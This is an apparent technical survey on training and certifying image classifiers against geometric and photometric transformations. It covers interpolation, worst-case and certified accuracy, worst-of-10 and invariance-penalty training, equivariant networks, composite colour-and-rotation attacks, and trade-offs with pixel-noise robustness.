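# Training and certifying neural networks against geometric and photometric transformations

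## What it means for a classifier to withstand a family of transformations

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each label and return the one with the highest score. A network can label nearly all photographs in a test collection correctly and still fail on the same photographs after a small rotation, shift or change of brightness. Geometric transformations, such as rotations, shifts, scalings and shears, move the contents of the picture, while photometric transformations, such as changes of brightness and contrast, alter pixel values without moving anything. Researchers have responded to these failures by training networks on transformed images and by proving for a given image that no transformation within a stated range changes the label.

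Take one image x and one classifier f. A transformation has a parameter k, such as an angle, and turns x into a new image φ(x, k). The parameter may consist of several numbers: an angle plus a horizontal and a vertical shift makes three. The parameter range S is the set of values under consideration, for example all angles from −10° to 10°, and the images φ(x, k) for all k in S form the transformation family of x. The classifier withstands this family if

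f(φ(x, k)) = f(x) for every k in S.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, state the goal of certification in this form. The goal is difficult because the statement must hold at every angle. There are infinitely many angles between −10° and 10°, so a thousand successful tests still leave angles unchecked. The statement also concerns a single image, and it can hold even if the classifier gets that image wrong at every angle.

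Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured the smallest combination of shift, rotation and scaling that changes a classifier's label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, this change was hardly visible for images of average robustness or less. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, extended such measurements to networks for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Transformations also seemed to offer some protection against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to force a wrong label, because these images often lost their effect when the camera angle changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame that protection with a method called expectation over transformation. It searches for an altered image x′ that maximises the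 average of log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)) over transformations t drawn at random from a chosen distribution, where P is the network's probability for the label the attacker wants, d measures the visible difference and λ sets its weight. Each step draws fresh transformations and follows the averaged gradient. By treating the rendering of a solid object as the transformation, they designed and 3D-printed a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, and "turtle" in only 2.

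### From the parameter to the pixels

A program builds a geometrically transformed image backwards. Put the origin at the centre of the picture, with u running to the right and v running upwards. For each position (u, v) in the new image, the program applies the inverse transformation T⁻¹ to find the point of the original that lands there. That point usually falls between pixel centres, so the program interpolates a value from its neighbours:

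x′(u, v) = I( T⁻¹(u, v) ).

Working backwards from each new pixel gives it exactly one value, whereas moving the old pixels forwards would leave holes. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) gives the inverses as follows.

| Transformation | Parameter | Inverse matrix, row by row | Source point of (u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle θ, anticlockwise | (cos θ, sin θ), (−sin θ, cos θ) | (u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ) |
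| Translation | shifts p and q | (1, 0), (0, 1), then subtract (p, q) | (u − p, v − q) |
| Scaling | λ, greater than −1 | (1/(1+λ), 0), (0, 1/(1+λ)) | (u/(1+λ), v/(1+λ)) |
| Horizontal shear | γ | (1, −γ), (0, 1) | (u − γv, v) |

Under a 90° rotation, the pixel at (1, 0), one step to the right of the centre, takes its value from (0, −1), one step below the centre. Papers use different conventions, which matters when comparing ranges. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) write the scaling factor as 1/λ, so λ = 1 leaves the image unchanged in their notation, while λ = 0 does so in the table.

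The usual interpolation rule is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four pixels around the source point:

I(u, v) = sum over all pixels of (pixel value) · max(0, 1 − |u − uₘ|) · max(0, 1 − |v − vₙ|),

where (uₘ, vₙ) is the position of each pixel. Every pixel a full step or more away gets weight zero. Suppose the source point lies a quarter of the way across and halfway up a square whose corner pixels are 0.2 (lower left), 0.6 (lower right), 0.4 (upper left) and 0.8 (upper right). The two left corners each get weight 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, the two right corners 0.125, and the new pixel is 0.4.

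Bilinear interpolation is continuous, but it has kinks where the source point crosses a pixel centre. For example, if a white pixel (value 1) lies on a vertical white line one pixel wide against black, moving its source point 0.3 pixels left or right lowers its value to 0.7. If a rotation moves the source point 0.3 pixels right and a shift moves it 0.3 pixels left, the two cancel and the pixel stays white, but adding their separate effects would predict a loss of 0.6. In *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, Bounja and Sakat (2026) derived a joint formula that accounts for this interaction for small rotations and shifts. In a test on 16,384 transformed photographs, adding the separate effects gave wrong predictions about whether the label would change in 12.0% of cases, compared with 10.2% for the joint formula. This difference is modest, but it is a reason to examine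 combined transformations together.

Rotating or shifting an image also requires pixel values from outside the original frame, which a padding rule supplies. Common choices are black, a copy of the nearest border pixel, and a mirror image of the picture across its border. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that networks lost considerable accuracy when the padding at test time differed from the padding in training. They also enlarged the canvas so that no part of the picture could leave the frame, and the networks still failed on rotated and shifted images, so lost content does not explain the failures. For rotation, Li and colleagues in *TSS* black out everything outside the largest centred circle, because a pixel's value is hard to bound if it jumps from picture to padding at some angle. On a square image this removes about a fifth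 of the area, and their guarantee then applies to the picture without its corners.

Photometric changes need no interpolation. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a contrast change a and a brightness change b turn a pixel x into

min(1, max(0, (1 + a)·x + b)).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.7. Pixels of 0.8 and 0.9 would become 1.06 and 1.18, but the outer functions cut both to 1, so the difference between them disappears. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) chains the operations into one function of all the parameters, which finds the source point, interpolates, then adjusts contrast and brightness.

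### Why limits on single pixels do not cover a shift

Much of the work on provable robustness concerns a different set of images. It allows each pixel to change by at most some small amount ε, independently of all the others. Such a guarantee does not extend to shifts, as a 5 × 5 image shows. Let the image be black (0) except for a white (1) middle column:

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
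|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every row of the original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every row after a shift of 0.1 pixels to the right | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Every row after a shift of 1 pixel to the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The one-pixel shift changes 10 of the 25 pixels by the full distance from black to white. A pixel-by-pixel guarantee therefore needs ε = 1 to include the shifted image. With ε = 1 it also includes every other possible 5 × 5 image, so only a classifier that always returns the same label could satisfy it. Even the shift of a tenth of a pixel changes values by 0.1, whereas the earlier guarantees that Yang and colleagues cite on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are for ε = 1/255, about 0.004.

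Giving each pixel its own interval only partly helps. For shifts from 0 to 1 pixel to the right, column 3 falls from 1 to 0 and column 4 rises from 0 to 1, with the two always adding up to 1. Separate intervals ignore this constraint, so they include images in which both columns are white or both are black, which no shift in the range produces. The true family is far smaller. Shifts have two parameters regardless of the number of pixels, so the family is at most a two-dimensional surface in a space with one dimension per pixel.

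Pixel distance also misrepresents how far a picture has moved. In the example, shifting the line by one pixel or by two gives images equally far from the original, because the line no longer overlaps its old position in either case. Fawzi and Frossard made this point with rotated shapes, so they measured the length of the path through all the intermediate images instead. Consistent with this, Engstrom and colleagues found that training networks against small pixel changes did not make them more robust to rotations and shifts overall.

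### Four measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of untransformed test images that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under random transformations is the share it labels correctly when each image is transformed using one randomly drawn parameter. Worst-case accuracy is the share it labels correctly under the most damaging transformation that an attack finds in the range. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that the label stays the same over the whole range.

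High accuracy on randomly transformed images is weak evidence about the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on randomly rotated and shifted images. It scored 90.0% on clean images and 90.9% on random transformations, but 58.9% against a systematic search of the same range. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy if the attack also tries the untransformed image, but accuracy on random transformations can, as it did here.

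Certified accuracy cannot exceed worst-case accuracy for the same classifier, images and range. If an image counts towards certified accuracy, its label is correct for every k in the range, so no attack confined to that range can succeed and the image also counts towards worst-case accuracy. The difference between the two figures comes from images that the attack did not cause the classifier to mislabel but the verifier could not certify. The true share of robust images lies between the two figures. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attacks as over-estimating robustness and verification as under-estimating it.

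Certified accuracy depends on which images are tested. Yang and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network against small combined changes of scale, angle, contrast and brightness. Its certified accuracy was 49% on the 100 images used in an earlier study, but 42.3% on the full test set of 10,000. A comparison between papers that used different images can therefore be off by several percentage points.

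### What a proof may promise

A verification method takes a classifier, an image and a range of transformation parameters, and returns either "verified" or "not verified". It is sound if it never returns "verified" when some parameter in the range would change the image's label. A sound method can still return "not verified" when no parameter in the range would change the label, and one that always did so would be useless. Exact methods avoid both errors, but Li, Xie and Li note that exact verification is NP-complete even for the simpler case of small pixel changes, so the known exact algorithms become impractical on large networks.

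Practical tools therefore usually compute a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. If the bound is above zero for every rival throughout the range of transformations, the classifier is robust on that image. If the bound is negative for any rival, the result is inconclusive, because the classifier may fail somewhere in the range or the bound may be too loose.

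A deterministic certificate is a proof of this kind that holds with no probability of error. A probabilistic certificate rests on random samples and may be wrong with a small stated probability, which *TSS* sets at 0.1%. On its test sets of 500 images, that rate allows at most half a wrongly certified image on average. This hardly matters for a benchmark, but a safety case would have to account for it explicitly. Yang and colleagues call sampling-based methods inherently unsound and possibly inadequate for uses such as autonomous driving. They also object to the computation required, since the guarantee applies to a modified classifier that may need up to 10,000 evaluations of the network per image. However, sampling-based methods have scaled to larger datasets.

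Both kinds of proof use the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change as its input changes, to cover the parameters between those tested. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if |g(k₁) − g(k₂)| ≤ L·|k₁ − k₂| for all pairs of inputs. Suppose the margin changes by at most 2 units per degree of rotation and equals 0.8 at 10°. It must then stay positive at every angle less than 0.4° away. To cover the range from −10° to 10°, it is enough to divide it into 26 equal pieces and find a margin of at least 0.8 at the middle of each. Overestimating L keeps the proof valid but requires more checks. If the best available limit was 20 units per degree, the same argument would need 251 pieces.

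## Training on random and worst-case transformations

The obvious way to make a classifier robust to rotations and shifts is to include rotated and shifted images in its training data. Engstrom and colleagues measured how much robustness this provides and found two methods that provide more. Their study first circulated in 2017 and appeared at a conference in 2019. Several later groups adopted its range of transformations and attacks.

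### Searching for the most damaging rotation and shift

The range covers rotations of up to 30° in either direction, combined with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. That means 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 24 pixels on ImageNet. An attacker wants the combination of angle and shifts that maximises the network's loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of looking for it:

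- Gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It needs access to the inside of the network.
- Grid search tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, 775 in all. It needs only the network's answers.
- Worst-of-k draws k random combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. It also needs only the answers.

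The table gives the accuracy (in %) that remained after each attack. "Augmented" networks had trained on random transformations from the same range.

| Attack | MNIST, standard | CIFAR-10, standard | ImageNet, standard | CIFAR-10, augmented | ImageNet, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 | 90.02 | 65.96 |
| Gradient search | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 | 85.92 | 66.05 |
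| Worst-of-10 | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 | 79.92 | 50.62 |
| Grid search | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 | 58.92 | 32.90 |

Grid search over combined shifts and rotations cut the accuracy of the standard networks from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Much of the damage comes from combining the two. On MNIST, the standard network kept 89.8% accuracy against the worst shift and 71.0% against the worst rotation. If shift and rotation errors were independent, the network would classify about 64% of the images correctly under both, but its accuracy in the combined search was only 26%.

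Gradient search was a weak attack. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's accuracy under gradient search was 62.69%, slightly above the 60.93% it scored on one random transformation per image. Gradient search did not lower the augmented ImageNet network's accuracy at all. This surprised researchers, because gradient methods reliably find damaging changes when the attacker can alter every pixel a little. Such an attacker has thousands of directions to move in, and the different peaks of the loss tend to be about equally high.

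An angle and two shifts give only three parameters to search, and the loss surface over them has many low peaks. For example, if the loss along the angle axis has a low peak at 4° and a high one at 17°, a search that starts at 2° climbs to 4° and stops, because every small step away lowers the loss. On MNIST the surface has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction. Having so few parameters also makes grid search practical, whereas the possible changes to the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image are too many to enumerate.

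Worst-of-10 works better than 200 gradient steps because the network fails on many images over a sizeable part of the range. If a fifth of all combinations fool the network on an image, ten random draws miss all of them with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That probability rises to 82% if only one combination in fifty fools it. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few grid points that fooled the network, but a significant minority had 20% or more of the grid. The angles that fooled it on a single image often fell in several separate intervals, with correct answers in between.

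### Random augmentation, worst-of-10 training and voting

Random augmentation adds one step to ordinary training, which is to apply a random transformation from the range to each image, every time it is used, before computing the loss. Engstrom and colleagues used both the attack's range and a wider one, with rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to 13%.

Worst-of-10 training replaces the random transformation by a search. For each training image the program draws ten random transformations, runs the network on all ten results and keeps the one with the highest loss. It then adjusts the network's weights using that one image. This is a rough way of solving

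minimise over the weights: average over images of [ max over k in S of loss(f(φ(x, k)), y) ],

where y is the correct label and S the parameter range. An exact solution would need the true maximum for every image at every step, and a grid search during training would multiply the training time by a factor in the hundreds. Ten draws need ten forward passes (computing the network's output) and one backward pass (computing how to adjust the weights), where ordinary training needs one of each. Training takes about six times as long.

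Voting changes how the classifier makes predictions without changing how it is trained. It applies several random transformations to the input image, with shifts of up to 5% and rotations of up to 15°, and returns the label the classifier predicts most often. This works if damaging transformations are isolated, because angles near a damaging one then mostly produce the right label. Randomized smoothing, a certification method, bases its guarantee on a vote of this kind.

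The next table gives the accuracy (in %) for every combination. The number after each training method is the largest angle used in training.

| Data and training | Clean | Random | Grid search | Clean, with vote | Grid search, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 26.02 | 98.71 | 18.80 |
| MNIST, augmentation 30° | 99.53 | 99.35 | 95.79 | 99.41 | 95.32 |
| MNIST, augmentation 40° | 99.34 | 99.31 | 96.95 | 99.25 | 97.65 |
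| MNIST, worst-of-10, 30° | 99.48 | 99.37 | 97.32 | 99.40 | 96.95 |
| MNIST, worst-of-10, 40° | 99.42 | 99.39 | 97.88 | 99.41 | 98.47 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 | 80.37 | 7.85 |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation 30° | 90.02 | 90.92 | 58.90 | 92.70 | 69.65 |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation 40° | 88.83 | 91.18 | 61.69 | 92.50 | 76.54 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10, 30° | 91.34 | 92.35 | 69.17 | 93.38 | 77.33 |
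| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10, 40° | 91.00 | 92.11 | 71.15 | 93.40 | 81.52 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 | 73.19 | 40.21 |
| ImageNet, augmentation 30° | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 | 72.44 | 44.46 |
| ImageNet, augmentation 40° | 66.19 | 67.58 | 33.86 | 71.46 | 46.98 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10, 30° | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 | 74.92 | 56.45 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10, 40° | 74.64 | 71.36 | 50.23 | 73.38 | 56.23 |

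On MNIST, random augmentation nearly solves the problem. On ImageNet, it lowers clean accuracy by ten points and raises accuracy against the grid search by less than three. Worst-of-10 training on ImageNet raises accuracy against the grid search by about twenty points without lowering clean accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues summarize their ImageNet result by comparing 56% accuracy for worst-of-10 training with voting to 34% for augmentation without voting. Voting raises the augmentation figure to 47%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the training, since voting adds only about four points to the 52.76% that worst-of-10 training reaches alone.

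In all six pairs in the table, networks trained on rotations up to 40° gain more from the vote than those trained up to 30°, and on MNIST the 30° networks lose a little. This is probably because an attacker can rotate the image by 30° and the vote can then add another 15°, so the network has to classify images rotated by up to 45°. The standard CIFAR-10 network, which had not trained on rotations, lost 12 points of clean accuracy when it voted on rotated copies.

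### Penalising changes in the output

Worst-of-10 training asks for the right label on a damaging image. It does not ask directly for the same output on the original and the transformed image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (a different Yang from the one behind *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*), added a penalty that does. In its simplest form the training minimises the average of

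loss(f(x), y) + λ · max over x′ in G(x) of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²,

where f(x) is now the network's list of scores, G(x) is the transformation family of x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if the scores are the same throughout the family. A second version replaces the squared distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of label probabilities departs from another. Either penalty can also accompany worst-case training, in which case the loss on the most damaging x′ replaces loss(f(x), y).

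The paper also proves that robustness to transformations need not reduce clean accuracy. A family is the set of transformed versions of one image, such as slightly tilted versions of one photograph. If a network's outputs differ across a family, the worst-case loss scores every image in it by the worst of those outputs. Replacing these outputs with the single output that does best on average cannot raise that loss, so a network with the lowest possible worst-case loss gives the same output for every image in a family.

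If the tilt carries no information about the label, every image in the family has the same label probabilities, so the same output is best for every tilt. A network can therefore give the same output for every tilt without performing worse on clean images either.

The argument assumes that the network architecture can represent every function that is constant on each family, and that training finds the true minimum over unlimited data. It also assumes that each image belongs to exactly one family, which requires the stored pixels to determine the underlying picture completely. Interpolation and cropping violate this requirement because they lose information. Finally, it assumes that the label does not depend on the transformation, which is reasonable for a digit tilted by 30° but false for a 6 turned by 180°.

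The position of a given photograph within its family is also unknown in practice. If natural photographs of an object tilt by up to 15° either way, a search must allow 30° in each direction to cover the whole family from any starting point. From a photograph already tilted by 15°, the search can then reach 45°, which is outside the family. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss in the theorem.

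Yang and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The figures are percentages averaged over five training runs, and "grid" is accuracy after a search over 775 transformations.

| Method | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.48 | 18.85 | 92.11 | 9.52 |
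| Random augmentation | 93.97 | 82.60 | 89.93 | 58.29 |
| Penalty on random transformations | 96.16 | 90.69 | 89.33 | 73.50 |
| Worst-of-10 training | 96.03 | 90.35 | 91.76 | 71.17 |
| Worst-of-10 training with penalty | 96.13 | 92.71 | 90.41 | 77.47 |
| Rotation-equivariant network | 96.07 | 25.12 | 93.39 | 16.85 |
| Rotation-equivariant network, random augmentation | 95.05 | 84.90 | 93.08 | 71.64 |

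The penalties in the table use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 28.8% to 22.5%, a relative reduction of 22%. The relative reduction on SVHN was 24%. The penalty adds little to the training time. With only one random transformation per image, it still gives slightly lower error on both datasets than worst-of-10 training without it, in a fraction of the training time. Raising the number of random transformations per image from ten to twenty brought little improvement and took about three times the training time.

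On SVHN, where the numbers naturally appear at varying angles, clean accuracy rose along with robustness, as the theorem allows. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points, so the theorem does not describe what happens there with limited data. The reported gains may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose λ using results on the test images. But they obtained improvements over a wide range of λ, so this choice probably does not explain the whole effect.

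They also found that a gradient search of only five steps, used during training, produced networks at least as robust as worst-of-10 training did, with up to 78.9% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 when a penalty was added. Gradient search is therefore useful for training even though it measures robustness poorly, perhaps because training repeats the search on each image many times from different random starting points.

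### Networks that build in the symmetry

A designer can build rotation handling into a network's architecture instead of training the network on rotated images. A layer is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way, and a network is invariant if rotating its input leaves its prediction unchanged. Most designs achieve these properties by applying several rotated copies of each filter. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* by Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) reported that such networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than ordinary ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

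The results in the last table show that this advantage is limited. The equivariant network handles quarter turns and mirror images by design, but the attack uses other transformations. A quarter turn moves every pixel of a square image exactly onto another pixel, whereas a rotation by 20° requires interpolation. Without augmentation, the network scored 16.85% against the grid on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.52% for an ordinary network. With augmentation it reached 71.64%, about the same as an ordinary network after worst-of-10 training. Two other designs learn to undo the transformation before classifying. Adding rotated training images raised their scores on SVHN from 13% to 84% and from 37% to 79%.

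Yang and colleagues also trained a separate network to estimate the angle and shift, so that a program could undo them before a second network classified the image. When the program subtracted the estimate from the attacker's own parameters and transformed the original image once, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83% to 84%, higher than for any method in the table. A deployed system could not do this because it does not know those parameters. When the program instead reversed the transformation on the attacked image, accuracy fell to between 43% and 45%, because the second transformation lost more of the picture.

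Another approach rotates every image to a standard orientation by a fixed rule. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, computed the average direction in which an image gets brighter and rotated the image until that direction pointed upwards. Any network that follows then receives the same input for every rotated copy of a picture. Similarly, if a lamp adds 0.1 to every pixel and none reaches the maximum value, subtracting the image's average brightness removes the change completely.

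When all 360 whole-degree rotations were tested, instead of only those within ±30°, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.3% after standard training, 44.7% after random augmentation, 50.2% after worst-case training and 52.3% with a penalty added. Alignment raised it to 68.6% for a network trained without random rotations and to 71.1% for one trained with them. Worst-case training over the full circle also lowered clean accuracy from 94.0% to 69.3%, whereas training over ±30° hardly lowered it. Alignment kept clean accuracy between 85% and 88%.

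Alignment would give exact invariance on continuous images, but on a pixel grid, interpolation changes the image slightly at each angle. This can change both the computed direction and the label, so worst-case accuracy remains well below the average of 82% to 84%. These methods also need a new design for each kind of transformation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes progress on equivariant networks as consisting largely of new architectures for one transformation or a few related ones. Training methods need only a program that can produce the transformed images.

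### Scale, colour and combined changes

Grid search takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) added shear of up to 20° and separate horizontal and vertical scale factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Testing five values of each new parameter would increase the grid from 775 points to 96,875.

The proposed alternative is an evolutionary search, which stores the most damaging transformation found so far for each training image. On the next pass through the data, it tries a random variation of the stored transformation. If the variation does more damage, it replaces the stored one and the search radius grows by a factor of 1.5. If not, the radius shrinks by about 10%, so four failures cancel one success. The method assumes that the most damaging transformation changes slowly while the network learns. If that transformation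 changes abruptly, the search has to find it again. A restart rule resets the radius when it becomes too small.

For colour and lighting, the most detailed study is by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared at a conference in 2023. Their attack combines changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast with rotation, and optionally with pixel noise, meaning a small independent change to every pixel. Hue is a position on the colour wheel and saturation is the strength of the colour. For each change the attack adjusts a strength δ by repeated steps,

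δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∂loss/∂δ) ),

where α is the step size and "clip" returns δ to the nearest value in its permitted range.

The order of the transformations affects the result. Increasing the brightness of a 0.5 pixel by 0.2 and then multiplying by a contrast factor of 1.5 gives 1.05, which the program clips to 1. The reverse order gives 0.95. Six transformations have 720 possible orders, and trying them all for every image would take too long.

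The attack therefore treats the order as something it can adjust gradually. It keeps a table of weights with one row for each position in the sequence and one column for each change, and every row and column adds up to 1. At position i it applies all n changes to the current image and blends the results:

xᵢ = zᵢ₁·A₁(xᵢ₋₁) + … + zᵢₙ·Aₙ(xᵢ₋₁),

where Aⱼ is the j-th change and zᵢⱼ its weight at position i. The final blend depends smoothly on the weights, so a gradient step can shift them in the direction that raises the loss. The program then rescales rows and columns alternately, in 20 rounds, until they again add up to about 1. Finally it assigns one change to each position according to the weights. Compared with a random order, the chosen order raised the attack's success rate by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet, on average.

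Composite adversarial training uses such attacks to produce the training images. It starts from a network already trained against pixel noise, because training from scratch was unstable. The table shows the accuracy (in %) of a ResNet-50 when the attack chooses the order of its transformations.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, colour, light and rotation | CIFAR-10, same plus pixel noise | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, colour, light and rotation | ImageNet, same plus pixel noise |
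|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Against pixel noise only | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 | 62.4 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Composite, random order | 82.3 | 66.0 | 18.8 | 60.0 | 38.9 | 11.8 |
| Composite, chosen order | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Composite training lowered clean accuracy by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. Training against pixel noise alone lowered it by 8 and 14 points, so most of the loss comes from making the networks resistant to noise. The networks trained only against noise did worse than standard ones against changes of colour, light and rotation. Choosing the order of the transformations during training made little difference against attacks without pixel noise and a few points' difference against attacks with it, but raised the training time on CIFAR-10 from 16 to 28 hours on eight GPUs.

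The advantage of composite training grows with the number of changes. On ImageNet, the standard network scored 50.9% against hue changes alone and the composite-trained one 51.0%. Adding saturation and rotation lowered the scores to 33.4% and 44.5%, and adding brightness and contrast as well lowered them to 21.1% and 38.9%. Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading robust networks by resistance to composite attacks and by a standard test for pixel noise. The two rankings correlated only weakly, at 0.36 and 0.38 depending on how the attack ordered its steps.

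These accuracies are probably too high, because the attack searches for its rotation angle with gradient steps, which performed poorly in the tests by Engstrom and colleagues. A grid search over the angle would likely find more failures.

### Rotation and pixel noise together

An attacker may rotate an image or add pixel noise, so a classifier should resist both, but training against one can weaken resistance to the other. Engstrom and colleagues found that their MNIST network trained against pixel noise scored 1.2% in the grid search over rotations and shifts, compared with 26% for the standard network.

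In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that this conflict is unavoidable for one artificial task. Each image has one strong pixel, which reveals the label fairly reliably, and many weak pixels, which reveal little individually but whose sum reveals the label. A little noise on every pixel reverses the weak ones but barely affects the strong one. A small rotation or shift moves the strong pixel to one of N positions, where a classifier cannot tell it from the others, but leaves the sum of the weak pixels unchanged.

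A classifier that relies on the strong pixel resists noise but fails under shifts, and one that relies on the weak pixels does the opposite. If N is the number of possible shifts, any classifier's average error rate under the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. For large N, this bound is close to the error rate of guessing. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49.

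Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against both noise and rotations and shifts, using whichever attack produced the higher loss for each image. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against noise had 71.0% accuracy under noise but 8.7% when the attacker could choose between the attacks. The jointly trained network had 65.7%. On MNIST, the jointly trained network had 83.8%, while separately trained networks had 91.4% against noise and 94.6% against rotations and shifts. Joint training therefore gave accuracy 5 to 8 points lower than the weaker of the two networks trained against a single attack.

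Part of that loss of accuracy may reflect imperfect training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, rotated and shifted images had black pixels along their edges. A program could match the specialist networks' average accuracy across the two attacks by detecting these pixels and sending each image to the appropriate specialist. The jointly trained networks did not learn to do this. They also reached 100% accuracy on their training images under attack, which suggests that they memorised those images to some degree.

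A network that resists each of the two changes separately may not resist a combination of weaker versions of both. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine, for example, 40% of the permitted rotation and shift with 60% of the permitted noise, the joint network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

Training on random rotations leads to a similar conflict. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary and equivariant networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Training on a wider range of random rotations, up to 180°, made the networks' answers more consistent on rotated images but less consistent under pixel noise. Training against stronger noise had the opposite effect.

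Their theorem concerns another artificial task, in which a single strong pixel matches the label with probability p. If accuracy under random rotation is at least 1 − η, accuracy under noise is at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p. With 99% accuracy under rotation, accuracy under noise is therefore at most 89% for p = 0.9 and 34% for p = 0.6. The conflict is more severe when the pixel is less informative, but the theorem does not quantify it for photographs.

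Training networks for robustness to rotation and to adversarial pixel noise one after the other did not help, because they lost the first kind of robustness while learning the second. Kamath and colleagues obtained a better balance by rotating each image at random, then adding adversarial noise, and increasing the difficulty of both step by step. These results do not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, which compares accuracy under transformations with accuracy on clean images and does not involve pixel noise.

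### Newer networks

The worst-case figures so far come from studies published between 2017 and 2022, mostly on versions of the ResNet, a network design from 2015. They do not show how current pretrained models would perform under the same searches. In July 2026, Jiao, Chen and colleagues reported average performance in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*. They applied crops, rotations, general affine distortions and changes of scale to ImageNet validation images and tested every network on the same transformed images. The table gives accuracy in %, with results for their own training method after the slash.

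| Network | Untransformed | Crop | Rotation | Affine | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.34 / 80.22 | 72.58 / 72.61 | 67.65 / 68.34 | 77.82 / 78.45 | 75.82 / 76.67 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.75 / 83.45 | 78.07 / 77.94 | 75.38 / 75.22 | 80.04 / 80.83 | 78.89 / 79.71 |

Of the four transformations, rotation reduces accuracy the most, by almost 13 points for the ResNet-50 and more than 8 for the newer ConvNeXt-B. Because no attacker chose these transformations, worst-case accuracy over the same ranges can only be lower or equal. In the older ImageNet experiments, standard networks were about twice as accurate on random transformations as under grid search, but that ratio may not hold for other networks and ranges.

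The new training method fine-tunes a trained network. For each image the network classifies correctly and confidently, a search identifies a small set of regions sufficient to support the label. The program then transforms the image and penalises the network if the corresponding regions no longer support the label in the same order. The average gain on transformed images was 0.55 points for the ResNet-50 and 0.33 for the ConvNeXt-B, although the ConvNeXt-B became slightly worse on crops and rotations. These gains are far smaller than those from worst-of-10 training, but the two are not directly comparable, because the new method's gains are averages and the others are worst-case figures. On the vision transformer used to measure training time, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

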